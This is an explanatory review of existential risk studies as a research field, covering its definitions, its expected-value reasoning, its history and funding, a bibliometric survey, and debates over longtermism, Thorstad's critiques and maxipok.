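# Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies as a Research Field: Aims, Methods and Approach to Technology Governance

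## What existential risk studies is and how it began

Existential risk studies is a field of research on threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Its researchers come from philosophy, computer science, biology, climate science, law and other disciplines, and many of the most productive ones work at a few small institutes in Britain and the United States. They give some attention to natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but they mainly study human-made dangers, especially those from emerging technologies. Emerging technologies are those still in development, such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology, whose full effects nobody has observed yet.

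*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists four tasks for the field: identifying existential and catastrophic risks, working out what could cause them, understanding what such calamities would mean ethically, and devising strategies to prevent or mitigate them. Cremer and Kemp worked in the field themselves, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge, and their paper goes on to attack its moral assumptions and politics. The tasks call for different kinds of evidence. Whether a virus could reach every continent is an empirical question, while how bad it would be to lose all future generations is a philosophical one. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers too often conflate the two.

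### What counts as an existential risk

The term "existential risk" in its present sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by scope (one person, a group, the whole world) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A car theft is a loss its owner can endure, while a genocide is local in scope but terminal for the people it destroys. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They threaten to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In one of his examples, the makers of a machine far more intelligent than people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing them in the process.

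The second half of that definition covers disasters that leave people alive. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording to specify that extinction must be premature and that the potential lost must be for desirable development. He named four classes of existential risk, defined in relation to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, stagnate permanently below it, reach it in a dismally flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects. A stable world regime that permanently blocked technological change would count as stagnation even if people under it lived decently, though Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would not accept that such a case belongs among existential risks.

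Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, left technological maturity out of his definition. He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted from his book in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*), and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) divides these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Ord's wording is simpler than Bostrom's, but somebody still has to decide which futures are worth having in order to say what humanity's "potential" is.

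In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that defining existential catastrophe as human extinction is too narrow. The definition would have to specify early extinction, since physics guarantees that humanity will die out eventually. It would also leave out a nuclear war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level forever, or a change of climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves also identifies a problem with requiring that the future really was lost. People living just after a world dictatorship took power could not know whether it would last, so they could not yet call it an existential catastrophe. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed a definition that avoids this problem. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.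 Expected value depends on what is likely at the time, so a takeover that will probably last counts from the first day, even if it later collapses.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. The term includes existential risks, which are the most extreme cases, and also disasters that would leave humanity's long-term prospects intact. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* brought the term into use. According to the book's web page, an earthquake that kills 10,000 people would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million would, even if it spared some region. The institute saw no need to draw an exact line between the two. Such a pandemic would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity's long-term prospects would survive it. Later authors have often set the threshold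 for a global catastrophe at a tenth of humanity, now more than 800 million people, which is about eighty times the pandemic's death toll. Figures for "global catastrophe" from different authors can therefore refer to very different events.

### Probability, expected value and the parts of a risk

Analysts usually define risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. In a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2009) observed that a very unlikely event can therefore be a substantial risk if it is bad enough. The difficulty lies in estimating the probability.

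The probability of some events can be estimated from a base rate, meaning how often events of the same sort have happened before. Bostrom cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide strikes the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century.

No such record exists for an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, or for a machine that escapes human control. For these risks, researchers use subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes an event will happen. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that either contains a hungry lion or does not. A person outside who cannot tell has good reason to treat the cave as unsafe. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but he still calls the test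 the first human-made existential risk, because people at the time did not know enough to rule the danger out.

A drawback of subjective probabilities is that they describe a person's state of information as well as the world, and two well-informed people can hold very different ones. People can eventually check ordinary forecasts against the outcome to see whose was more accurate, but nobody would be left to do this if a forecast of extinction came true.

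Bayes' theorem keeps such numbers from being arbitrary by giving a rule for changing them. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a laboratory has leaked a virus, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then gets a test result that is ten times as likely if there was a leak as if there was none. She multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%. If she had started at zero, no result could have changed her estimate, because any number times zero is zero. Bayesians therefore refuse to give any outcome a probability of zero, however outlandish it looks, which explains some of the stranger entries on the field's lists of dangers.

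The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme with a 1% chance of saving a million lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10,000 lives. By this measure, it is better than a programme certain to save 5,000. When the whole human future is at stake, even a tiny chance of protecting it can outweigh a large and certain benefit, and much of the field's moral argument is about whether to accept that result.

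A further set of concepts comes from the study of ordinary disasters, which divides a risk into hazard (the harmful event), exposure (who or what the event can reach) and vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage). Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas of the University of Copenhagen applied these concepts to existential risk in 2018. In the case of a supervolcano, the hazard is the eruption. It dims sunlight around the world, which exposes people who live nowhere near the volcano. The vulnerability is a food supply that fails when harvests do. Nobody can stop the eruption, but governments can reduce the vulnerability by storing food. The analysis also implies that a society that is fragile enough could succumb to a hazard that a sturdier one would survive.

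### From the atomic scientists to three waves of research

Stories about the end of the world are as old as writing, but in nearly all of them somebody survives, on Earth or in an afterlife. Beard and Torres (2024) argue in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, that the idea of humanity dying out completely and permanently from natural causes is recent. Scientists largely denied that any species could go extinct until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) showed that certain bones belonged to mammoths and mastodons. They didn't agree on any practical way that all people might die until after 1950.

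Scientists who had helped build the first atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed disarmament, followed in 1957. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail across the world.

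Beard and Torres see a pattern in this work that the later field inherited. The scientists took one cause at a time and traced a single chain from it to disaster. Many also opposed measures to make people less vulnerable, such as civil defence, because they doubted these would work and worried that a promise of protection would weaken the case against the weapons.

Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper that Bostrom published while at Yale. Earlier authors had mostly written about particular dangers. Bostrom put them all into one category and asked what they had in common. Beard and Torres divide the research from that point on into three "waves".

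The first wave of existential risk studies grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and a form of utilitarianism that aims to maximize total well-being. The future its members wanted depended on new technologies, and they studied the dangers because those same technologies might destroy that future.

The second wave came after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with the resources they have. Many of them adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They ranked causes by importance, by how much further effort could achieve, and by how few people were already working on them. AI safety ranked near the top and climate change lower, partly because so many people were already working on climate change. In these years, expected value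 and Bayesian probability became the field's shared concepts, and surveys of expert opinion became one of its regular methods.

Researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy shaped the third wave. They are less interested in maximising future value than in how connected systems fail. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed classifying catastrophes by the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and the failure to prevent or contain it. The legal scholar and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann complained that the field favoured "sexy" risks, which are sudden, tidy and technological, over slow and messy ones such as soil erosion and freshwater shortages.

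The waves overlap. Beard and Torres stress that they are not schools or social groups, that scholars have moved between them, and that none replaced the one before. Writing in 2020, they thought longtermist effective altruists made up a large part of the field and perhaps a clear majority. Beard and Torres also belong to the field they describe, and their third wave includes Torres's own research on what kinds of people might choose to destroy the world.

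### Institutes and money

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it was the field's best-known institution until it closed in April 2024. By then the field had several other centres. Seth Baum, a risk scholar, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants, began in 2014. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that ruins harvests.

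The Cambridge centre is still operating in 2026, as one of three research centres in the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. Its stated subject is risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Its director is Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, according to the institute's staff page *Sonja Amadae*. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. The centre is small, with a full-time team of fourteen, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page. It also relies on donors for basic posts. The Future of Life Institute awarded $1 million, and its support made it possible to recruit an earlier director, Matthew Connelly, who was to start in July 2023, according to the funder's *University of Cambridge* grant page.

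Most of the money that Cremer and Kemp traced came from a few very rich people in technology. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million to work on risks from AI. Those totals overstate the field's budget, since some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk.

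### What a count of the literature shows

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) provide the best measure of the field's size in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for every document containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Many had little to do with the subject, because authors also use "existential risk" for threats to an industry or a single patient.

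To sort them, the team used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less when more documents cite it, so a book cited by a hundred documents in the set adds only a hundredth of a point to the similarity of any two of them. Software then grouped the documents into clusters. The team dropped those with almost no references in common with the rest, then read titles and abstracts and removed clusters that most team members judged irrelevant. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundational texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

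Output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The yearly figures still include some documents that mention the terms only in passing, but a separate bibliography that researchers checked by hand shows the same trend. Output clearly dipped only in 2020, when papers on pandemics increased but the other clusters shrank or did not grow. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to COVID-19. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI. Thinking about existential risk began with nuclear war, but that topic has no cluster of its own, probably because its specialists formed a separate field decades earlier and never needed the newer terms.

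Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada have smaller but substantial shares, and very few publications come from outside the richer countries. The search phrases were in English, which must exaggerate this imbalance somewhat. A program that guesses gender from first names classed about 75% of authors as men, and none of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Men make up around 85% of authors on food security and resilience, while the pandemic and biotechnology clusters are closest to an even balance.

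Several of the reviewers work in the field they assess, at the Cambridge centre or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, two of the institutes they identify as hubs. Open Philanthropy funded the study. They were nonetheless blunt about the field's narrowness, and they published their data and code. They consider the field now "firmly established", although it has no journal of its own. As recently as 2022, *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* still treated how the field could pursue a coherent scientific approach as an open question.

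A count of this kind also misses a lot of research, and more in some areas than in others. Much technical research on AI safety appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and an earlier survey that Jehn and colleagues cite found only a small fraction of it in academic outlets. The Effective Altruism Forum carries similar work on other risks. Scholarly catalogues do not index these posts, so AI's real share of the field's effort is probably well above a quarter. The count also omits blogs, newspaper essays, and unpublished company and government reports. It can miss research on these dangers that uses neither search phrase, such as Jehn's own 2024 paper on seaweed as food after a nuclear war.

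## Why the field ranks extinction above other disasters

Most researchers in existential risk studies start from the judgement that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than a war that killed nearly everyone, even though it would cause only slightly more deaths. The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended this judgement in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

### Parfit's comparison

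Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He wanted to know whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third. With today's population of 8 billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would kill 80 million more. Parfit still thought the step from the 99% war to extinction was by far the worse one, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Survivors of a 99% war could rebuild over some centuries, and their descendants might flourish for a very long time.

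People need not be utilitarians to agree. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains that those who care more about science, art or human rights than about happiness can reach the same verdict if they expect the best of these things to lie ahead. But the comparison depends on two beliefs about the future. The first is that the survivors of the 99% war could recover, since otherwise the war would also destroy most of what is to come. The second is that life will, on the whole, be worth living. Someone who expected the far future to be mostly misery would have no reason to want a long one.

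### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives extinction could prevent by calculating how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took it to contain 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star powered a computer that performed 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind required about 10¹⁷, the stars could sustain 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time. Delaying settlement by a century would then mean roughly 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom's lower estimate leaves out simulated people and assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star. Under that assumption, each second of delay would mean more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

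Bostrom argued from these figures that a utilitarian should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", rather than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so we would lose only a minute fraction of what they offer through a delay of a few decades, but all of it through extinction. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 1% of the whole future, or 10 million years if that future lasts a billion. Bostrom concluded that such a reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

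He later offered "maxipok" as a rule of thumb for anyone trying to do good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* also contains a more modest calculation that leaves out space travel and simulated minds. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A programme that lowers the probability of losing all this by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would have an expected value of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

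Nearly all of that number comes from people who do not exist yet. Counting only the 8 billion alive now, the same reduction in the probability of extinction saves 80 lives in expectation. The figure of 100 million assumes that creating a good life is as valuable as saving one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. With a discount of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a present one, and most of the lives in Bostrom's sum come far later than that. Many philosophers think a benefit's date alone cannot make it matter less, but economists routinely discount future harms and benefits by several percent a year.

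The calculation also depends on two less obvious premises. The first is that the programme would give humanity a chance of surviving for a billion years, when it might make only one century safer. The second is that a 1-in-100-million chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is worth as much as saving 100 million for certain.

Bostrom also considered the "person-affecting" view, on which people have duties to those who exist or will exist, but no duty to bring more people into being. Extinction would then be bad mainly because the roughly 6 billion people alive in 2003 would each lose about 40 years of life. He judged this loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not override all other priorities.

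If people now alive had even a 1% chance of surviving long enough to benefit from the settlement of the universe, their own gain might be astronomical. Because they would have to live to see it, they have a reason to want technology to arrive sooner, even if that means accepting some danger.

### Duties to the past and the present

Ord's *The Precipice* adds reasons that do not depend on the size of the future population. An existential catastrophe would terribly harm the people alive at the time, and it would betray everything that earlier generations built. Hear This Idea develops the second reason with Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Many people worked on projects they could not finish, trusting later generations to continue and benefit from them.

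Ord also asks readers to think of humanity as a single young agent that can have its own virtues and vices. His list of "civilisational virtues" includes prudence, patience, compassion, stewardship and solidarity. A civilisation that gambled with its own survival would be imprudent, like a reckless teenager, whatever the expected value of the gamble.

These arguments widen the field's appeal, but they support a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Cremer and Kemp point out that the arguments explain why extinction matters under many moral theories without showing that the far future outweighs everything else. A debt to one's ancestors, for example, does not grow with the number of one's descendants. The argument based on the interests of people now alive is the most robust of the three because hardly anyone rejects it, but its strength depends on the probability of extinction. Lowering that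 probability by a full percentage point would save 80 million present lives in expectation, which could justify a very large budget even without counting future generations.

### How small a probability deserves attention

Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre, makes a case for caution that does not require adding up future lives either. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) draws on a principle from everyday safety management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency rooms already follow this principle when they admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because turning away someone who is having one would be far worse than a false alarm.

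Price directed the argument at a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argues that people who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof, since wrongly dismissing a real one could lead to billions of deaths. His standard for acceptable risk is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, some three serious accidents a year. He offers the resulting rate, roughly one accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI that could threaten the species. The comparison is cruder than it looks because the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and AI development has no obvious equivalent unit.

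Critics object that the principle could forbid almost anything. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and promises him an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the man thinks the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Philosophers call a person who always accepts such bets "fanatical".

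Price replies that people must rely on experts to separate serious warnings from fanciful ones, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI if the experts' estimates are trustworthy, but it does not defend Bostrom's programme, with its 1-in-100-million chance.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton suggests a far lower threshold of 5 in 10¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, argue that efforts to reduce existential risk have a chance of success above any sensible threshold. They note that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They suggest that a billion dollars of careful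 spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Unlike the cycling risk, which can be calculated from recorded deaths, that lower bound is a subjective probability.

Another response is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. If the chance of a benefit is small enough, no increase in its size can then compensate. But the good a person can do today would depend, oddly, on how much value already exists elsewhere, such as in ancient societies or on undiscovered inhabited planets.

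### What if the danger never passes?

The philosopher David Thorstad grants the longtermists their moral premises and their use of expected value. In *High risk, low reward* (2023) he argues that the case for an astronomical payoff still fails if existential risk is as high as many in the field believe. His starting point is a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same probability *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

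*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people made this century perfectly safe and changed nothing afterwards, they would be certain of this century and then face the same prospects as before. The total would therefore rise by one century, from four to five at 20% risk and from 999 to 1,000 at 0.1%. More generally, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains *f* × *v*, so halving it gains half a century whether the risk was 20% or 2%.

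A reduction measured in percentage points, rather than as a fraction of the risk, is worth less when risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% gains a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% gains half a century, because humanity will probably die out soon anyway in the riskier world. A century of human life is still enormously valuable, with billions of lives in it, so the model leaves a strong case for large reductions in risk. But it no longer multiplies the value of a reduction by millions of later centuries, which made even the tiniest reduction look more valuable than anything else.

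Assuming that the future improves does not fully restore that multiplication. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 centuries when the risk per century is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. Assuming that one action could protect every later century does not help much either. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century.

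Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, which require humanity to survive for a billion years, or 10 million centuries. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires an average risk of less than two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than the field's more pessimistic estimates for this century. On those estimates, even the seemingly trivial risk reduction in Bostrom's example, "one-millionth of one percentage point", would require an immense improvement in safety.

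Thorstad also reworks a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, the cost was as low as 13 cents per year of life saved. They left out the chance that something other than a pathogen would destroy humanity. With a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost in that model rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending protects only the present century, it is $250 to $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100, so biosecurity would remain worthwhile by the standards of many governments but would no longer be better than every alternative.

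### A temporary period of danger

Longtermists can avoid these results if the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species gains the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to control that power. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time, so cutting the risk now helps to secure that long future. *High risk, low reward* gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, for different lengths of the dangerous period and different levels of risk afterwards.

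| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The benefit of reducing extinction risk is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. It makes sense for the first person to put everything into surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

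Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so quickly. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make later centuries more dangerous still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow in wisdom, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would make the risk thousands of times smaller. Greater international unity would help, for example, because a world government would care about everyone's survival, not just that of one country's citizens. But some countries already have such a large share of the world's population that Thorstad thinks unification could make survival at most twenty times as important to a government.

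Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, out of a total existential risk of 1 in 6. An engineered pathogen could travel with the settlers. Thorstad is also unpersuaded by an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety.

He leaves aside the important possibility that a sufficiently capable AI system, or a government that controlled one, might end the time of perils by managing all the other dangers. Creating such a system would also be dangerous, but humanity would face that danger mainly once rather than every century. Since AI accounts for most of the risk in Ord's estimate, the model of constant risk fits the field's main worry badly. But the claim that a powerful AI system would keep people safe for thousands of centuries would need a separate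 argument.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies more simply that the time of perils does not have to be likely. On the table's most favourable assumptions, a 1% chance of it reduces the cut's expected value from 160 centuries to 1.6, still sixteen times the value of the same cut if the danger never ends. If the later risk fell to one in a million per century, the cut would be worth about 16,000 centuries, and a 1% chance of that is worth 160.

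Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The hypothesis claims that risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay low for perhaps a million years without exception. He sees no reason to start from 1% for all of these claims together. He argues that anyone can invent a story with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. In a comment on the post, Yetter-Chappell answered that this story is not remotely as credible as the time of perils, and that his figure of 1% was only illustrative. Yetter-Chappell is right that calling the evidence for a hypothesis "inconclusive" does not make its probability negligible. But the expected payoff still depends on that probability, and neither has a method for estimating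 it.

Others dispute the premise that a long future is needed. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that very advanced technology might create immense welfare in a short time, so the stakes could be vast even if humanity eventually dies out. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. This view is not strong evidence for a long future, though its modesty may be sensible. A middling chance of lasting a billion years requires an average risk below about one in 10 million per century, so anyone who gives humanity that chance is already assuming that the danger will pass.

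### Whose values?

Thorstad accepts the field's moral premises for the sake of argument. Cremer and Kemp object both to the premises and to including them in the definition of existential risk. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which treats a new happy person as a gain) and strong longtermism (which gives the far future priority in some of the most important decisions). In their view, Bostrom's definition puts permanent technological stagnation in the same class as extinction because of this outlook.

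Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true, but they think researchers who claim to speak for humanity and who advise governments should not rely on one rare set of values when nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

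Their remedy is to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from two ethical questions: how bad extinction would be, and which forms of society are good or bad. Scientists could then estimate the chance that a pathogen kills everyone without first agreeing on how bad that would be. This would work well for extinction, because whether it happens is a matter of fact. It is harder to apply to a permanent dictatorship. Researchers could study how likely such a regime is and how long it might last, but they would choose to study it only because they already thought it bad.

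Longtermists deny that their case depends on utilitarianism. Bostrom argued in 2003 that his conclusion also holds for people who value relationships, noble character or beauty, as long as they think that more of these things is better and that when they exist does not matter. His conclusion does not require transhumanism either, since his figure of 10¹⁶ lives is based on ordinary people living on Earth. Cremer and Kemp nonetheless consider the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism weak so far. Bostrom's arithmetic still depends mainly on the premises that more is better and that timing does not matter, and he offers no argument against the view that an extra happy person does not make the world better.

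*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports experiments in Britain and the United States that tested whether the public shares Parfit's judgement, using a version of his three outcomes. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe whose survivors could recover. They seemed to focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. More of them agreed with Parfit when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and still more did when the future at stake was very good.

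Cremer and Kemp welcome these experiments as a start but stress that the answers depend heavily on how the questions are framed. A longtermist could argue that people accept the field's ranking of disasters once they think about the future, while a critic could argue that the researchers prompted them to accept it. The results still count against any claim that the ranking is simply common sense.

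### Surviving and flourishing

Some longtermists now question maxipok. "Better Futures", a series of essays published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that improving the future may matter as much as ensuring that humanity survives. An invented example shows how much a focus on survival can leave out. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of what it could. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%. However, perfecting a civilisation may be far harder than protecting one.

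*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later paper from Forethought, gives an example in which maxipok leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently entrench enough authoritarian control to make the future 5% less valuable. As a share of the value of a safe and free future, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

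In defence, Bostrom argues that likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. He suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation would tend to improve until it was close to the best possible. If so, reaching a very good future is nearly all that matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide outer space between them and use their shares well or badly, which would produce futures of every quality between very good and very bad.

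That argument matters for action now only if present choices can have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, point to the values that developers give advanced AI and the design of the first global institutions, either of which might become permanent. Thorstad's objection applies here too. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, a better world constitution would be expected to last only four centuries, however durable its institutions are.

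## How researchers look for unrecognised risks

Because people cannot prevent a catastrophe they have not thought of, researchers in existential risk studies put much effort into working out how a technology might cause disaster before it has harmed anyone, and sometimes before it exists. They list scenarios, classify them by how the damage would spread, collect ideas from panels of specialists and play out imagined crises as games. These techniques can identify dangers that deserve investigation but cannot establish how likely they are.

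### Bostrom's list and the nanotechnology warning

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential risks into four groups by outcome and gave each group a catch-all entry for causes he had not foreseen. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach what he calls posthumanity, a civilisation that technology has radically transformed. In a "shriek", they reach it but achieve only a tiny part of what would have been desirable, for instance because a single human mind running on a computer takes over. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

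Bostrom ranked eleven kinds of bang roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, came first. He imagined robots the size of bacteria that could feed on organic matter and copy themselves until they had eaten the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, and third was the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody might shut it down. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth.

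Bostrom put nanotechnology at the top of his list because he thought attackers would have the advantage. Destructive robots looked easier to design than a worldwide defence against them. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not require rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could spot. If two rival states both had the technology, each might gain by striking first.

More than twenty years later, nobody has built such a robot, and the danger is no longer one of the field's main concerns. According to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), the field's institutes mostly study AI, biology, natural hazards, nuclear weapons, climate and biodiversity, and global justice. The review mentions nanotechnology only as a worry of an earlier generation of scientists.

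This does not make the ranking a failed forecast in the strict sense, since Bostrom gave no date and offered the order as a basis for discussion. But putting the robots first depended on whether anyone could build them, and how soon, and his reasons do little to establish either. They mostly concern what would happen once the robots existed. His list has held up better than his ranking, since it included advanced AI and engineered pathogens, which now dominate the field. But Bostrom's own writing helped make them dominant, so their prominence is weak evidence that he was right about them.

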